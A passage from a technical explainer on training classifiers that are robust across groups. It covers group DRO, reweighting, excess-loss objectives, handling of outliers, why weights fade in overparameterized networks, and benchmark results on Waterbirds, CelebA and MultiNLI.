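1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta_q \ell}$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size.
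3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Move the parameters by $-\eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's weight.

In practice, they use small batches of examples instead of single ones.

The update is easier to follow in a simplified version that uses both groups' losses at once. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.0, with $\eta_q$ = 0.5. The first weight becomes $0.5e^{0.1} \approx 0.553$ and the second $0.5e^{0.5} \approx 0.824$. Dividing by their sum, 1.377, gives about 0.40 and 0.60. The model update then uses 0.40 times the first group's gradient plus 0.60 times the second's. If the losses stayed the same, the second group's weight would reach 0.88 after five updates and 0.98 after ten. Normally the extra weight lowers the second group's loss, often leaving the first group's loss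 higher than it would otherwise be, and the weights stop changing when the two losses are equal.

The actual algorithm draws from only one group per step, which makes the weights noisier. Drawing the first group would raise its weight to about 0.52 even though its loss is lower, while drawing the second would raise its weight to 0.62. Over many draws, the weight therefore still shifts toward the group with the higher loss.

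The step size $\eta_q$ controls how closely the algorithm follows the current worst group. At zero, weights that start equal stay equal, and the method becomes group balancing. At very large values, almost all the weight jumps to one group at a time. Oren and colleagues' earlier algorithm re-selected the topics with the worst average losses at every step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. The online algorithm gives weight to several groups, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, although some later papers describe group DRO as training only on the worst group at each step.

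If the loss is convex in the parameters, and the losses, gradients and parameters are all bounded, the worst-group loss of the parameters averaged over $T$ steps approaches the best achievable value at a rate proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$. Halving the error bound therefore takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows with the number of groups, $m$, so doubling $m$ takes slightly more than four times as many steps to reach the same bound. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) note in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* that drawing one example from every group at each step reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about $m$, to near the theoretical minimum. None of these guarantees covers neural networks, whose losses aren't convex in their parameters, though Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm behaves well on them. The algorithm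 adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training.

### Adjusting for group size

The algorithm compares training losses, but the developer cares about losses on new data. The gap between the two is usually larger for small groups. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model was 15.4 points less accurate on new waterbirds on land than on the 56 in the training set. For landbirds on land, with 3,498 training examples, the difference was 1.0 point.

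They therefore add an estimate of the gap to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left\{ \hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}.$$

Here $\hat R_g$ is the average training loss in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant that the developer tunes. The square root comes from theoretical bounds on overfitting, in which the gap between training and test loss shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The added term doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it would have no effect on training with a weighted average of losses, but it affects which group has the maximum and so counts as the worst. With $C = 2$, the term adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Waterbirds on land therefore count as the worse of the two groups until their training loss is about 0.23 below that of landbirds on land.

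| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy without → with adjustment | Average accuracy without → with adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 84.6% → 90.5% | 96.6% → 93.7% |
| CelebA | 86.7% → 87.8% | 93.5% → 93.4% |

These models also had a strong penalty on large parameters, which kept them from fitting the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, the adjustment removed more than a third of the worst group's errors but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. CelebA gained less because its gaps were more alike across groups. Setting $C$ too high overcorrects. At $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

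The Waterbirds result probably makes the method look a little better than it is. Sagawa and colleagues chose $C$ on a validation set that splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water. A developer who sets aside a random fifth of the training data would have only about 11 waterbirds on land for tuning $C$.

### When a fixed mixture gives the same model

Group DRO ends up with some set of weights, so a developer might hope to fix those weights from the start and use ordinary target weighting. With convex losses, suitable weights exist. Suppose a model has one parameter and its losses on two groups are

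$$R_1(\theta) = \theta^2, \qquad R_2(\theta) = (\theta - 1)^2 + 0.5.$$

The larger of the two losses is smallest at $\theta = 0.75$, where the curves cross and both losses equal 0.5625. If group 2 has a share $q$ of the mixture, the weighted loss is lowest at $\theta = q$. Target weighting with $q = 0.75$ therefore produces the same model as group DRO.

That share also has a special property. The lowest loss any model can reach on the mixture is $q(1-q) + 0.5q$, which is highest at $q = 0.75$, where it equals 0.5625. Sagawa and colleagues' proof rests on the general version of this fact. If the losses are convex and continuous and the set of parameters is convex, closed and bounded, the best worst-case loss equals the best achievable loss on the hardest mixture. Call that common value $v$, the hardest mixture $q^*$ and the group DRO solution $\theta^*$. Then

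$$R_{q^*}(\theta^*) \le \max_q R_q(\theta^*) = v = \min_\theta R_{q^*}(\theta) \le R_{q^*}(\theta^*).$$

The two ends are the same quantity, so everything between them is equal, and $\theta^*$ minimises the loss on $q^*$.

The weighted loss may have other minimisers that aren't robust. If the two losses are $\theta$ and $1 - \theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, the hardest mixture is half and half. Every $\theta$ then gives the same weighted loss of 0.5, but only $\theta = 0.5$ gives both groups a loss of 0.5. The result also doesn't make the group DRO problem easier, because finding $q^*$ is as hard as solving it. Common choices such as equal shares are guesses at $q^*$. In the example with two parabolas, equal shares give $\theta = 0.5$ and a worst-group loss of 0.75.

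With non-convex losses, suitable weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. The group DRO solution $\theta^*$ has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of weights leads to one of two other solutions, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, each with a worst-case loss of 1. The following losses produce this result.

| Parameter | Loss on first point | Loss on second point | Worst loss | Loss with equal weights |
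|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\theta^*$ | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.6** | 0.6 |
| $\theta_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

$\theta^*$ has a loss of 0.6 on both points, so its weighted average loss is 0.6 under any weighting. At least one point has half the weight or more, and the solution that fits that point perfectly has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighting never selects $\theta^*$.

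It is less clear how much this matters for real networks. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, show that under mild conditions, a group DRO solution is always a stationary point of some mixture, where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. That point can be a maximum of the weighted loss instead of a minimum. But they argue that the usual group DRO algorithms also fail to find the solution in that case, because they too follow the gradient of a weighted loss. They cite evidence that large networks rarely train through regions where the loss curves strongly downward, and conclude that in practice, running such an algorithm differs little from minimising the loss on a well-chosen mixture.

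*MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by considering predictions instead of parameters. Common losses such as cross-entropy are convex in the model's predictions even when they aren't convex in its parameters. In the counterexample, averaging the predictions of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ would give a loss of at most 0.5 on each point, better than $\theta^*$. The model there can't represent that average, but a sufficiently flexible one could. Thudi and Maddison prove that if the model can represent any bounded function, training on some fixed mixture does solve group DRO, and that mixture is again the one whose lowest achievable loss is highest. To find it, they fit a separate model to each group, use the models' predictions to estimate the lowest achievable loss on any given mixture, and search for the weights that make that loss largest. The method works even for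 boosted decision trees, which the online algorithm can't train because they have no fixed set of parameters to update by gradient steps. The guarantee assumes near-perfect fitting, and 56 waterbirds are too few for that.

### Loss that no model can remove

Group DRO compares groups by their losses, regardless of how low each group's loss could be. Suppose the clinic's Spanish messages are poor automatic transcripts of voicemails, so that any model gets at least 30% of them wrong, while the lowest possible error rate on English messages is 4%. Consider three more versions of the classifier.

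| Version | English error | Spanish error | Worst group | Largest excess over the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4% | 32% | 32% | 2 points |
| E | 5% | 30% | **30%** | **1 point** |
| F | 25% | 30% | **30%** | 21 points |

Versions E and F have the same worst-group error, so the group DRO objective provides no reason to prefer E, although F makes five times as many mistakes on English messages. It even ranks F above D. The online algorithm can produce a model like F because the Spanish loss stays higher than the English loss however long training lasts, so the weight on English messages shrinks toward zero and their gradients stop affecting the model.

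Target weighting doesn't have this problem. With a target of 30% Spanish, the three versions have average errors of 12.4%, 12.5% and 26.5%. The unavoidable Spanish errors add the same amount to every version's average, and any reduction in English errors still lowers that average.

In *Focus on the Common Good*, Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021) produced this failure in a simulation. They trained a linear classifier on three groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples and flipped 20% of the first group's training labels. This kept that group's loss above the others, so group DRO trained only on that group. Group DRO's worst-group loss on clean test data was 0.35. Their own method, which favours the group whose gradient most reduces the average loss over all groups, reached 0.25.

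Some groups are harder for reasons other than noisy labels. Słowik and Bottou give the example of images from bad cameras, where improving results slightly on the bad images could make them much worse on all the others. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026), the groups are patients who have had different medical tests. Even if two groups come from the same population, the one with fewer tests can have a higher unavoidable loss because its records contain less information.

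### Minimising the worst excess loss

The usual reply is to subtract each group's best achievable loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left[ R_g(\theta) - R_g^* \right], \qquad R_g^* = \min_{\theta'} R_g(\theta').$$

The difference is the group's excess loss, or regret. Oren and colleagues used an early form of it for topics in text, because without it their model concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories. Agarwal and Zhang developed the general theory in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022). In the table above, this objective selects version E. In the example with two parabolas, it selects $\theta = 0.5$ regardless of the constant in the second loss, whereas group DRO moves toward the second group as that constant grows.

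Agarwal and Zhang illustrate the difference with a choice between two guesses, 0.3 and 0.6, under squared loss. The first group's outcome is always 0.1. The second group's outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so even the best guess, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25.

| Guess | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | **0.03** |
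| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 |

The excess is relative to the better of the two guesses for each group. Group DRO picks 0.6, which is 0.03 better on the noisy group and 0.21 worse on the other.

Minimising excess loss can also go wrong, as Agarwal and Zhang show with three models.

| Model | Loss, group 1 | Loss, group 2 | Worst loss | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
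| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.5** |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | **0.51** | 0.51 |

(The table uses 0.51 for the third model's loss on group 1, which Agarwal and Zhang give as slightly above 0.5.) The excess-loss objective selects the second model, whose loss is 0.01 lower than the third's on group 1 but 0.5 higher on group 2. Group DRO selects the third, which is arguably the better choice. The problem comes from the first model, which is perfect on group 1 but useless on group 2, and so sets a standard for group 1 that no reasonable compromise can approach. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that overfitting could create such standards in practice.

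Subtracting $R_g^*$ also raises an ethical problem, because it treats a group's disadvantage as fixed even when the developer could remove it by buying better cameras or ordering more tests. Słowik and Bottou recommend first finding the best achievable loss for each group and asking whether those losses are acceptable. Acceptable losses can serve as the baselines for training. If a group's loss is too high, the developer should improve the data or the model. Reweighting won't help, since a shared model of the same kind can't do better on a group than the best model for that group alone.

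### Estimating the best achievable loss

The excess-loss objective requires $R_g^*$ for every group, and these values are not known in advance. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm estimates them from the training data and then refits the whole model in every round. Their theory suggests $n^2$ rounds for $n$ examples, or about 23 million for Waterbirds. Zhang and colleagues give a procedure for convex losses that needs less computation. It trains a separate model on each group, measures that model's loss on fresh examples, and runs a group DRO algorithm with those losses subtracted. The full procedure takes about three times as many examples as the group DRO stage alone.

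Errors in the estimates matter only if they differ between groups, because adding the same constant to every baseline leaves the worst group unchanged. Small groups are likely to have the largest errors. A model trained on 56 waterbirds may do badly on new ones because it had so few examples, which makes the estimate of the best achievable loss too high. Subtracting too high a baseline understates how much loss training could remove, so the group gets too little weight.

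Konti and colleagues try to guard against this. For each group, they hold out one part of the data at a time, train a model on the rest, and average the losses on the held-out parts. They choose the model by a second round of cross-validation within the remaining data, since choosing and testing it on the same patients would make the estimate too optimistic. They then lower the baseline by a margin based on how much the average varies when they resample the held-out losses. The margin is larger for groups with fewer patients, so, like Sagawa and colleagues' $C/\sqrt{n_g}$, it gives small groups more weight in the maximum. Konti and colleagues report up to 79% lower worst-group loss than earlier methods on medical data, but only part of that comes from the change of objective, because their system also trains the groups to share a common representation.

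### Outliers and very small groups

Subtracting a baseline corrects for noise throughout a group, but a few bad examples can also distort a small group's average. Three mislabelled pictures with a loss of 5 each would add 0.27 to the average loss of the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 0.004 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024) warn in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness* that a few such outliers can raise a whole group's loss and keep the model from fitting the other groups.

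Outliers do even more damage when the method has no group labels and trains on the hardest examples. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) tested this on COMPAS with CVaR and a divergence ball. Both methods were less accurate than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. When Zhai and colleagues removed the 1,000 of 5,049 examples that were hardest under ordinary training, both methods became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels brought the problem back but hurt ordinary training only slightly.

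Their remedy, DORO, discards a small fraction of the examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies the robust objective to the rest. The developer has to choose that fraction, which should be at least the share of outliers. But a correct example from a rare group can have as high a loss as a mislabeled one. On Waterbirds, discarding the 2% with the highest losses could remove every waterbird on land, since they make up only 1.2% of the data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no guarantee of converging and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

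A very small group can distort group DRO's training even when every label is correct. In another of Piratla and colleagues' simulations, three groups had 499, 499 and 2 examples, and the correct dividing line between the classes rotated by 30 degrees from one group to the next. The middle group's line was the best compromise for all three. Group DRO split its weight equally between the two outer groups, so half of the training signal came from two examples. Its worst-group test loss was 0.77, compared with 0.59 for their method, which trained mostly on the middle group.

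Having many groups makes this worse, since the highest of many noisy averages is often high only by chance. Liu and colleagues worked with product reviews grouped by reviewer, with 1,252 reviewers and about 75 reviews each. After each pass through the data, they ranked the groups by accuracy and gave extra weight to many of the worst ones. The weight fell slowly down the ranking so that no single reviewer could dominate training.

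## Why fine-tuned networks can ignore the weights

Target weighting and group DRO both multiply losses, so they have little effect when the losses are close to zero. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a large network until it gets all 1,000 training messages right with high confidence. The average loss is then close to zero on both the 50 Spanish messages and the 950 English ones. Any weighted average of these two losses is also close to zero, and so is the larger one. The network is therefore nearly optimal for all three training objectives, even if it gets 24% of new Spanish messages wrong.

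Holstege and colleagues' regression had one intercept for two groups, so some errors were unavoidable, and the weights determined where they occurred. A network that can fit all its training data doesn't have to trade errors on some examples for errors on others. Many settings of its parameters fit that data perfectly but behave differently on new messages, and the course of training determines which setting it reaches.

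### How the weights fade

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell 5,000 pictures of cats from 5,000 pictures of dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of either class. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, the weights had no clear effect on that number.

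The networks also tended to agree on individual images. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weighting but different random starting points. The comparison favours the first figure, because each of the 17 predictions was a majority vote over nine runs, but weights this extreme would normally produce very different classifiers. The result also held when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, because the network memorised the wrong labels too.

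A small example shows why the effect fades. Put one majority example at $-1$ on a line and one minority example at $+1$. The classifier's score is $s(x-b)$, where $b$ is the boundary between the classes and $s$ is the steepness. Under an exponential loss, which behaves like the usual cross-entropy loss once examples are well classified, a weight $w$ on the minority example gives a total of

$$L = w\,e^{-s(1-b)} + e^{-s(1+b)}.$$

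For a given steepness $s$ and weight $w$, the best boundary is $b = -\ln w/(2s)$. A weight of 6 moves the boundary 0.90 toward the majority example when $s = 1$, but only 0.09 when $s = 10$ and 0.009 when $s = 100$. Once both examples are on the correct side, training can always lower the loss by making the classifier steeper, so $s$ keeps growing and the boundary moves back toward the midpoint.

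The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, which is farthest from the nearest examples of each class. Byrd and Lipton drew on a theorem by Soudry and colleagues, which shows that linear classifiers approach this boundary whenever some line or plane separates the classes. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later formally explained the fading and extended the explanation to weights that the model learns during training. Weights can still help when training stops after a finite number of steps. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), they affect the error bound through the margins and through the balance between the training and target distributions.

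### Adaptive weights reach the same solution

Group DRO changes its weights during training, so results about fixed weights don't cover it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, analyse both kinds together. Their argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than examples. With weight $q_i^{(t)}$ on example $i$ at step $t$, gradient descent makes the update

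$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \sum_i q_i^{(t)}\left(\theta^{(t)\top}x_i - y_i\right)x_i.$$

Each training step adds some multiple of each training input $x_i$ to the parameters, so the final parameters equal the starting ones plus a linear combination of the $n$ inputs. A perfect fit imposes $n$ equations on the $n$ multipliers, and if the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination satisfies them. The weights therefore change the path and speed of training but not the final parameters.

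This argument requires the training loss to reach zero. Zhai and colleagues prove that it does if the learning rate is small and every weight converges to a positive value. They illustrate the result with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

For fully connected networks trained with squared loss and wide enough to behave almost like linear models, the gap between the predictions of weighted and ordinary training provably shrinks to zero as the width grows. The proof assumes that training never stops early and that both methods start from the same parameters. A developer can therefore still change the outcome by starting from a better pretrained model or by adding data.

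### Why the shared solution is bad for small groups

In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) suggest that large models tend toward solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 training pictures in which the background doesn't match the bird, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise the pictures in which the bird is hard to recognise. If those make up 10% of the 4,795 training pictures, there are about 480, so relying on the background takes less memorisation. A network that does this gets every training picture right but still fails on new pictures of waterbirds on land.

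One study tested the effect of model size by training networks of different widths on CelebA with group-balancing weights. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. The networks wide enough to fit all the training data had worst-group test errors above 60%, although their average error was lower. In a simulation with groups of equal size, making the model bigger no longer increased worst-group error.

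In a linear model, gradient descent favours the smallest parameters that fit the data, and each memorised example makes the parameters larger. "An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" analyses one setting where minority examples make up at most one in 2,001. It proves that a sufficiently large model gets at least two-thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small model trained on weighted examples gets less than a quarter wrong.

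### The regularisation experiment

In their 2019 paper on group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues tested whether the method works better when the network can't fit all its training data. They fine-tuned ResNet50, an image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They first trained each model until it fit the training data almost perfectly. They then trained them again, either stopping after a few epochs or raising the coefficient of the penalty on large parameters from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA.

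| Dataset and training | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 300 epochs | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds, 1 epoch | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA, 50 epochs | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
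| CelebA, 1 epoch | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI, 20 epochs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI, 3 epochs | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

After long training, the two objectives gave the same worst-group accuracy on CelebA and nearly the same on MultiNLI. But on Waterbirds, group DRO did 16.9 points better even though both models fit the training set perfectly, so a perfect fit doesn't always remove the difference between objectives in a finite run.

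Regularisation alone didn't help the worst group. It lowered ordinary training's accuracy on that group in both image datasets, because when a model can't fit every example, ordinary training puts the errors in the smallest groups. After one epoch on CelebA, ordinary training classified only 14.2% of the worst group correctly, even on the training data, compared with 85.1% for group DRO.

Sagawa and colleagues tried seven strong penalties between 0.01 and 10 on MultiNLI, and BERT's worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than with no penalty. The image results don't fully isolate the penalty's effect, because the runs with strong penalties also used a lower learning rate.

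### Stopping early and penalising large parameters

Both remedies keep the classifier from becoming too steep. In the two-point example, stopping at $s = 1$ preserves the full shift of 0.90, and a penalty on large parameters stops $s$ from growing without limit.

The penalty has to be strong enough to worsen the fit noticeably. Zhai and colleagues show that if a very wide network trained with a penalty and squared loss still reaches a training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary, unpenalised training by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Other common forms of regularisation may not help. Byrd and Lipton found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't preserve the effect of the weights. They think this is because dropout doesn't penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside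 a network, preserved some of the effect, but they couldn't explain how.

Average accuracy can fall substantially. Group DRO's average accuracy on CelebA was 2.9 points lower after one epoch than after 50. Byrd and Lipton raise another difficulty for a developer with a known target. The clinic's weight of 6 comes from its forecast, but the weight's effect depends on when training stops or how strong the penalty is, and neither is related to the share of Spanish messages. The clinic would have to tune both on held-out messages weighted to match its forecast.

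### Discarding data from the large groups

Subsampling works even when the network fits every training example, because it changes the data that the network has to fit. Cutting each Waterbirds group to 56 pictures leaves 224 in total. A network that relies on the background then has to memorise half of them, 112, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise only about 22 if one bird in ten is hard to recognise.

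In Sagawa and colleagues' 2020 experiments, a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4% of CelebA had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network trained on all the data with weights had a similar average error, 11.3%, but a worst-group error of 25.6%. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class changed their network's predictions, but weights meant to correct the resulting imbalance did not.

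Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, give a geometric explanation for maximum-margin classifiers. With a single feature, the boundary lies halfway between the most extreme examples of the two classes. A larger class usually has more extreme examples, which push the boundary toward the smaller class. If each class follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the most extreme of 950 examples lies about 3.2 from the centre of its class on average, and the most extreme of 50 lies about 2.2 from its own. The boundary therefore moves toward the smaller class by half the difference, about 0.5. Cutting the larger class to 50 examples removes this bias.

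If the examples are instead spread evenly between fixed limits, both classes have examples close to their limits and the boundary hardly moves. Subsampling then discards data without any benefit. Even where it helps, it reduces precision, as Stromberg and colleagues calculated.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an image network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way and tested it on the same birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained with no mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% on the original images and 94% on the grey ones. Both networks had learned useful features of the birds,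 but their final classifiers relied too much on the background.

Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, therefore refits only that classifier, on a small, group-balanced dataset. Refitting so few parameters takes little compute and limits the model's ability to memorise. They found that held-out data works much better than reused training data. The network has already fitted its training examples, so their features tend to make the old classifier look correct. Held-out examples expose errors that refitting on balanced data can correct.

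Retraining the last layer can't recover features that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues combined handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks, so that the digit predicted the correct answer in every training image. They couldn't reliably recover the difference between cars and trucks from the resulting network, but they could when 1% of the training images broke the pattern. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, the method can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. It also requires group labels for the held-out data, which may be scarce.

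### Learning a weight for each example

*Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Group-robust Sample Reweighting (GSR). GSR uses those scarce group labels to choose weights for the examples without group labels, rather than fitting the classifier to the group-labelled examples.

The developer first sets aside part of the training data, for example 10%, and trains the network on the rest in the ordinary way. The features then stay fixed, and each round of the second stage has three steps:

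1. Fit the last layer to the set-aside examples, using their current weights.
2. Measure the loss of each group on the small group-labelled set.
3. Estimate how a little more weight on each set-aside example would change those losses, and adjust the weights to help the groups that are doing badly.

The estimate for example $i$ and group $g$ is

$$\frac{dR_g}{dw_i} = -\nabla R_g^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i,$$

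where the gradients are with respect to the last layer's parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. A negative value means that more weight on the example would lower the group's loss. With a penalty on the last layer, the fitting problem is strictly convex, so the formula gives the exact derivative. Computing $H$ for the whole network would be far too expensive.

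Qiao and colleagues split the usual validation set in half, using one half to choose the weights and the other to choose among the resulting models. They report these worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% | 60.8% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | **88.3%** | 74.7% | 70.1% | 81.5% |
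| GSR without $H$ | 87.5% | 86.3% | 74.7% | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| GSR | **92.9%** | 87.0% | **78.5%** | **71.7%** | **82.5%** |

GSR's one-point lead over deep feature reweighting comes entirely from the two text datasets. GSR's mean is also slightly above the 82.0% for group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. The best models didn't give all groups equal total weight, and the weights varied widely within each group.

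GSR also copes well with wrong class labels. When Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in the set-aside data, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, because GSR gave nearly all the mislabelled minority examples weights close to zero. Group DRO lacks this protection. But they did not flip any labels in the group-labelled set, which GSR needs to detect the errors. GSR also lowers average accuracy, and it is limited by the features that ordinary training produced.

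### Weights that survive a perfect fit

Changing the loss can also keep the weights relevant. In *Importance Tempering*, Lu, Izzo and colleagues (2022) put a group's factor $f$ inside the exponential instead of in front of it. In the two-point example, the minority's loss becomes $e^{-fs(1-b)}$. As $s$ grows, the boundary approaches $b = -(1-f)/(1+f)$. With $f = 0.5$, it settles at $-1/3$, twice as far from the minority example as from the majority one, and further training doesn't move it back to the midpoint.

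Lu and colleagues prove a similar result, that smaller factors require larger margins, for a wide range of networks. When the groups are classes, their theory suggests factors proportional to the square root of class size. They tested this on ten classes of images, five of which had a hundredth as many training examples as the others. Accuracy on the worst class rose from 21.5% to 57.2%, and average accuracy rose from 67.5% to about 76.7%. The best factors differ when the groups aren't classes, so developers have to tune them.

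Lai and Muthukumar (2024), in *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime*, show how changing the size of such weights reduces one group's errors while increasing another's. They study a linear classifier with far more features than examples. Each weight $k_g$ multiplies the output the classifier must produce for group $g$, so it still affects the classifier when the fit is perfect. This is why their results don't contradict those of Zhai and colleagues, whose weights multiply the loss.

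If the true and spurious features are equally strong, each group's error falls roughly exponentially with

$$\alpha_g n_g, \qquad \alpha_g = \frac{n_g k_g^2}{\sum_h n_h k_h^2},$$

multiplied by a factor that is the same for both groups. The table applies this to 190 majority and 10 minority examples, the numbers in their simulations. Higher values mean lower error.

| Weight on the minority | $\alpha_g n_g$, majority | $\alpha_g n_g$, minority |
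|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 82.0 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 30.3 | 8.4 |
| 19 (ratio of group sizes) | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The first increases in the weight help the minority most. Raising it from 10 to 19 increases the minority's value by only 13% but cuts the majority's by more than two-thirds. In the simulation, the worst-group error fell until the weight reached 19, after which the majority became the worst group. A developer who also cares about average accuracy might prefer a smaller weight. The formula ignores constant factors, so it gives the shape of the trade-off but not actual error rates.

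### Language models and short training runs

Developers often fine-tune language models for only a few epochs, usually three or four for BERT, which may be too few for the weights to lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise sentences with the same meaning, its predictions under the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to stabilise. In Sagawa and colleagues' three-epoch run on MultiNLI, ordinary training got 91.5% of the training pairs right overall and 78.6% in the worst group. Many errors still remained to redistribute among groups, and group DRO's worst-group test accuracy was 11.7 points higher than ordinary training's.

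But weights can change the model without improving it. In a separate comparison on MultiNLI, also with three epochs, group balancing gave lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average (81.2% versus 82.8%) and on the worst group (64.8% versus 66.4%).

BERT is small by current standards, and both experiments trained it to choose among fixed labels. A model that generates text is even less likely to reach zero loss in one pass, because a sentence usually has many plausible continuations. This should help the weights keep their effect, although a large model trained repeatedly on the same texts may still memorise them.

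A run can also be short for one group and long for another. If the clinic samples its messages to match its forecast, three epochs of 1,000 draws show the model each Spanish message about 18 times and each English message about twice. The model may have memorised the Spanish messages while it is still learning from the English ones. The clinic can check by comparing each language's training loss with its loss on held-out messages. If the Spanish training loss is near zero but the held-out loss is high, giving the Spanish messages a larger weight will probably do little, and collecting more of them would be a better use of effort.

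## What benchmarks show about the cost of each choice

Published comparisons seldom show how each training method would perform at a forecast like the clinic's 30%, because the weighting they test is nearly always group balancing. They usually report only average and worst-group accuracy. Researchers also tend to choose the final version of every model by its worst-group accuracy on held-out data, which tunes even the balanced models for group DRO's goal. The results are therefore most informative about how much average accuracy each method gives up to help the worst group, and accuracy under other targets has to be calculated.

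### Ordinary training, balancing and group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues compared all three methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They balanced the groups by drawing from each with equal probability. For every method, they kept the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. On the image datasets, they tried three penalties on large parameters for each method. For group DRO, they also tried six values of the group-size adjustment at one of those penalties, for a total of eight settings.

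| Dataset | Accuracy | Ordinary | Balancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
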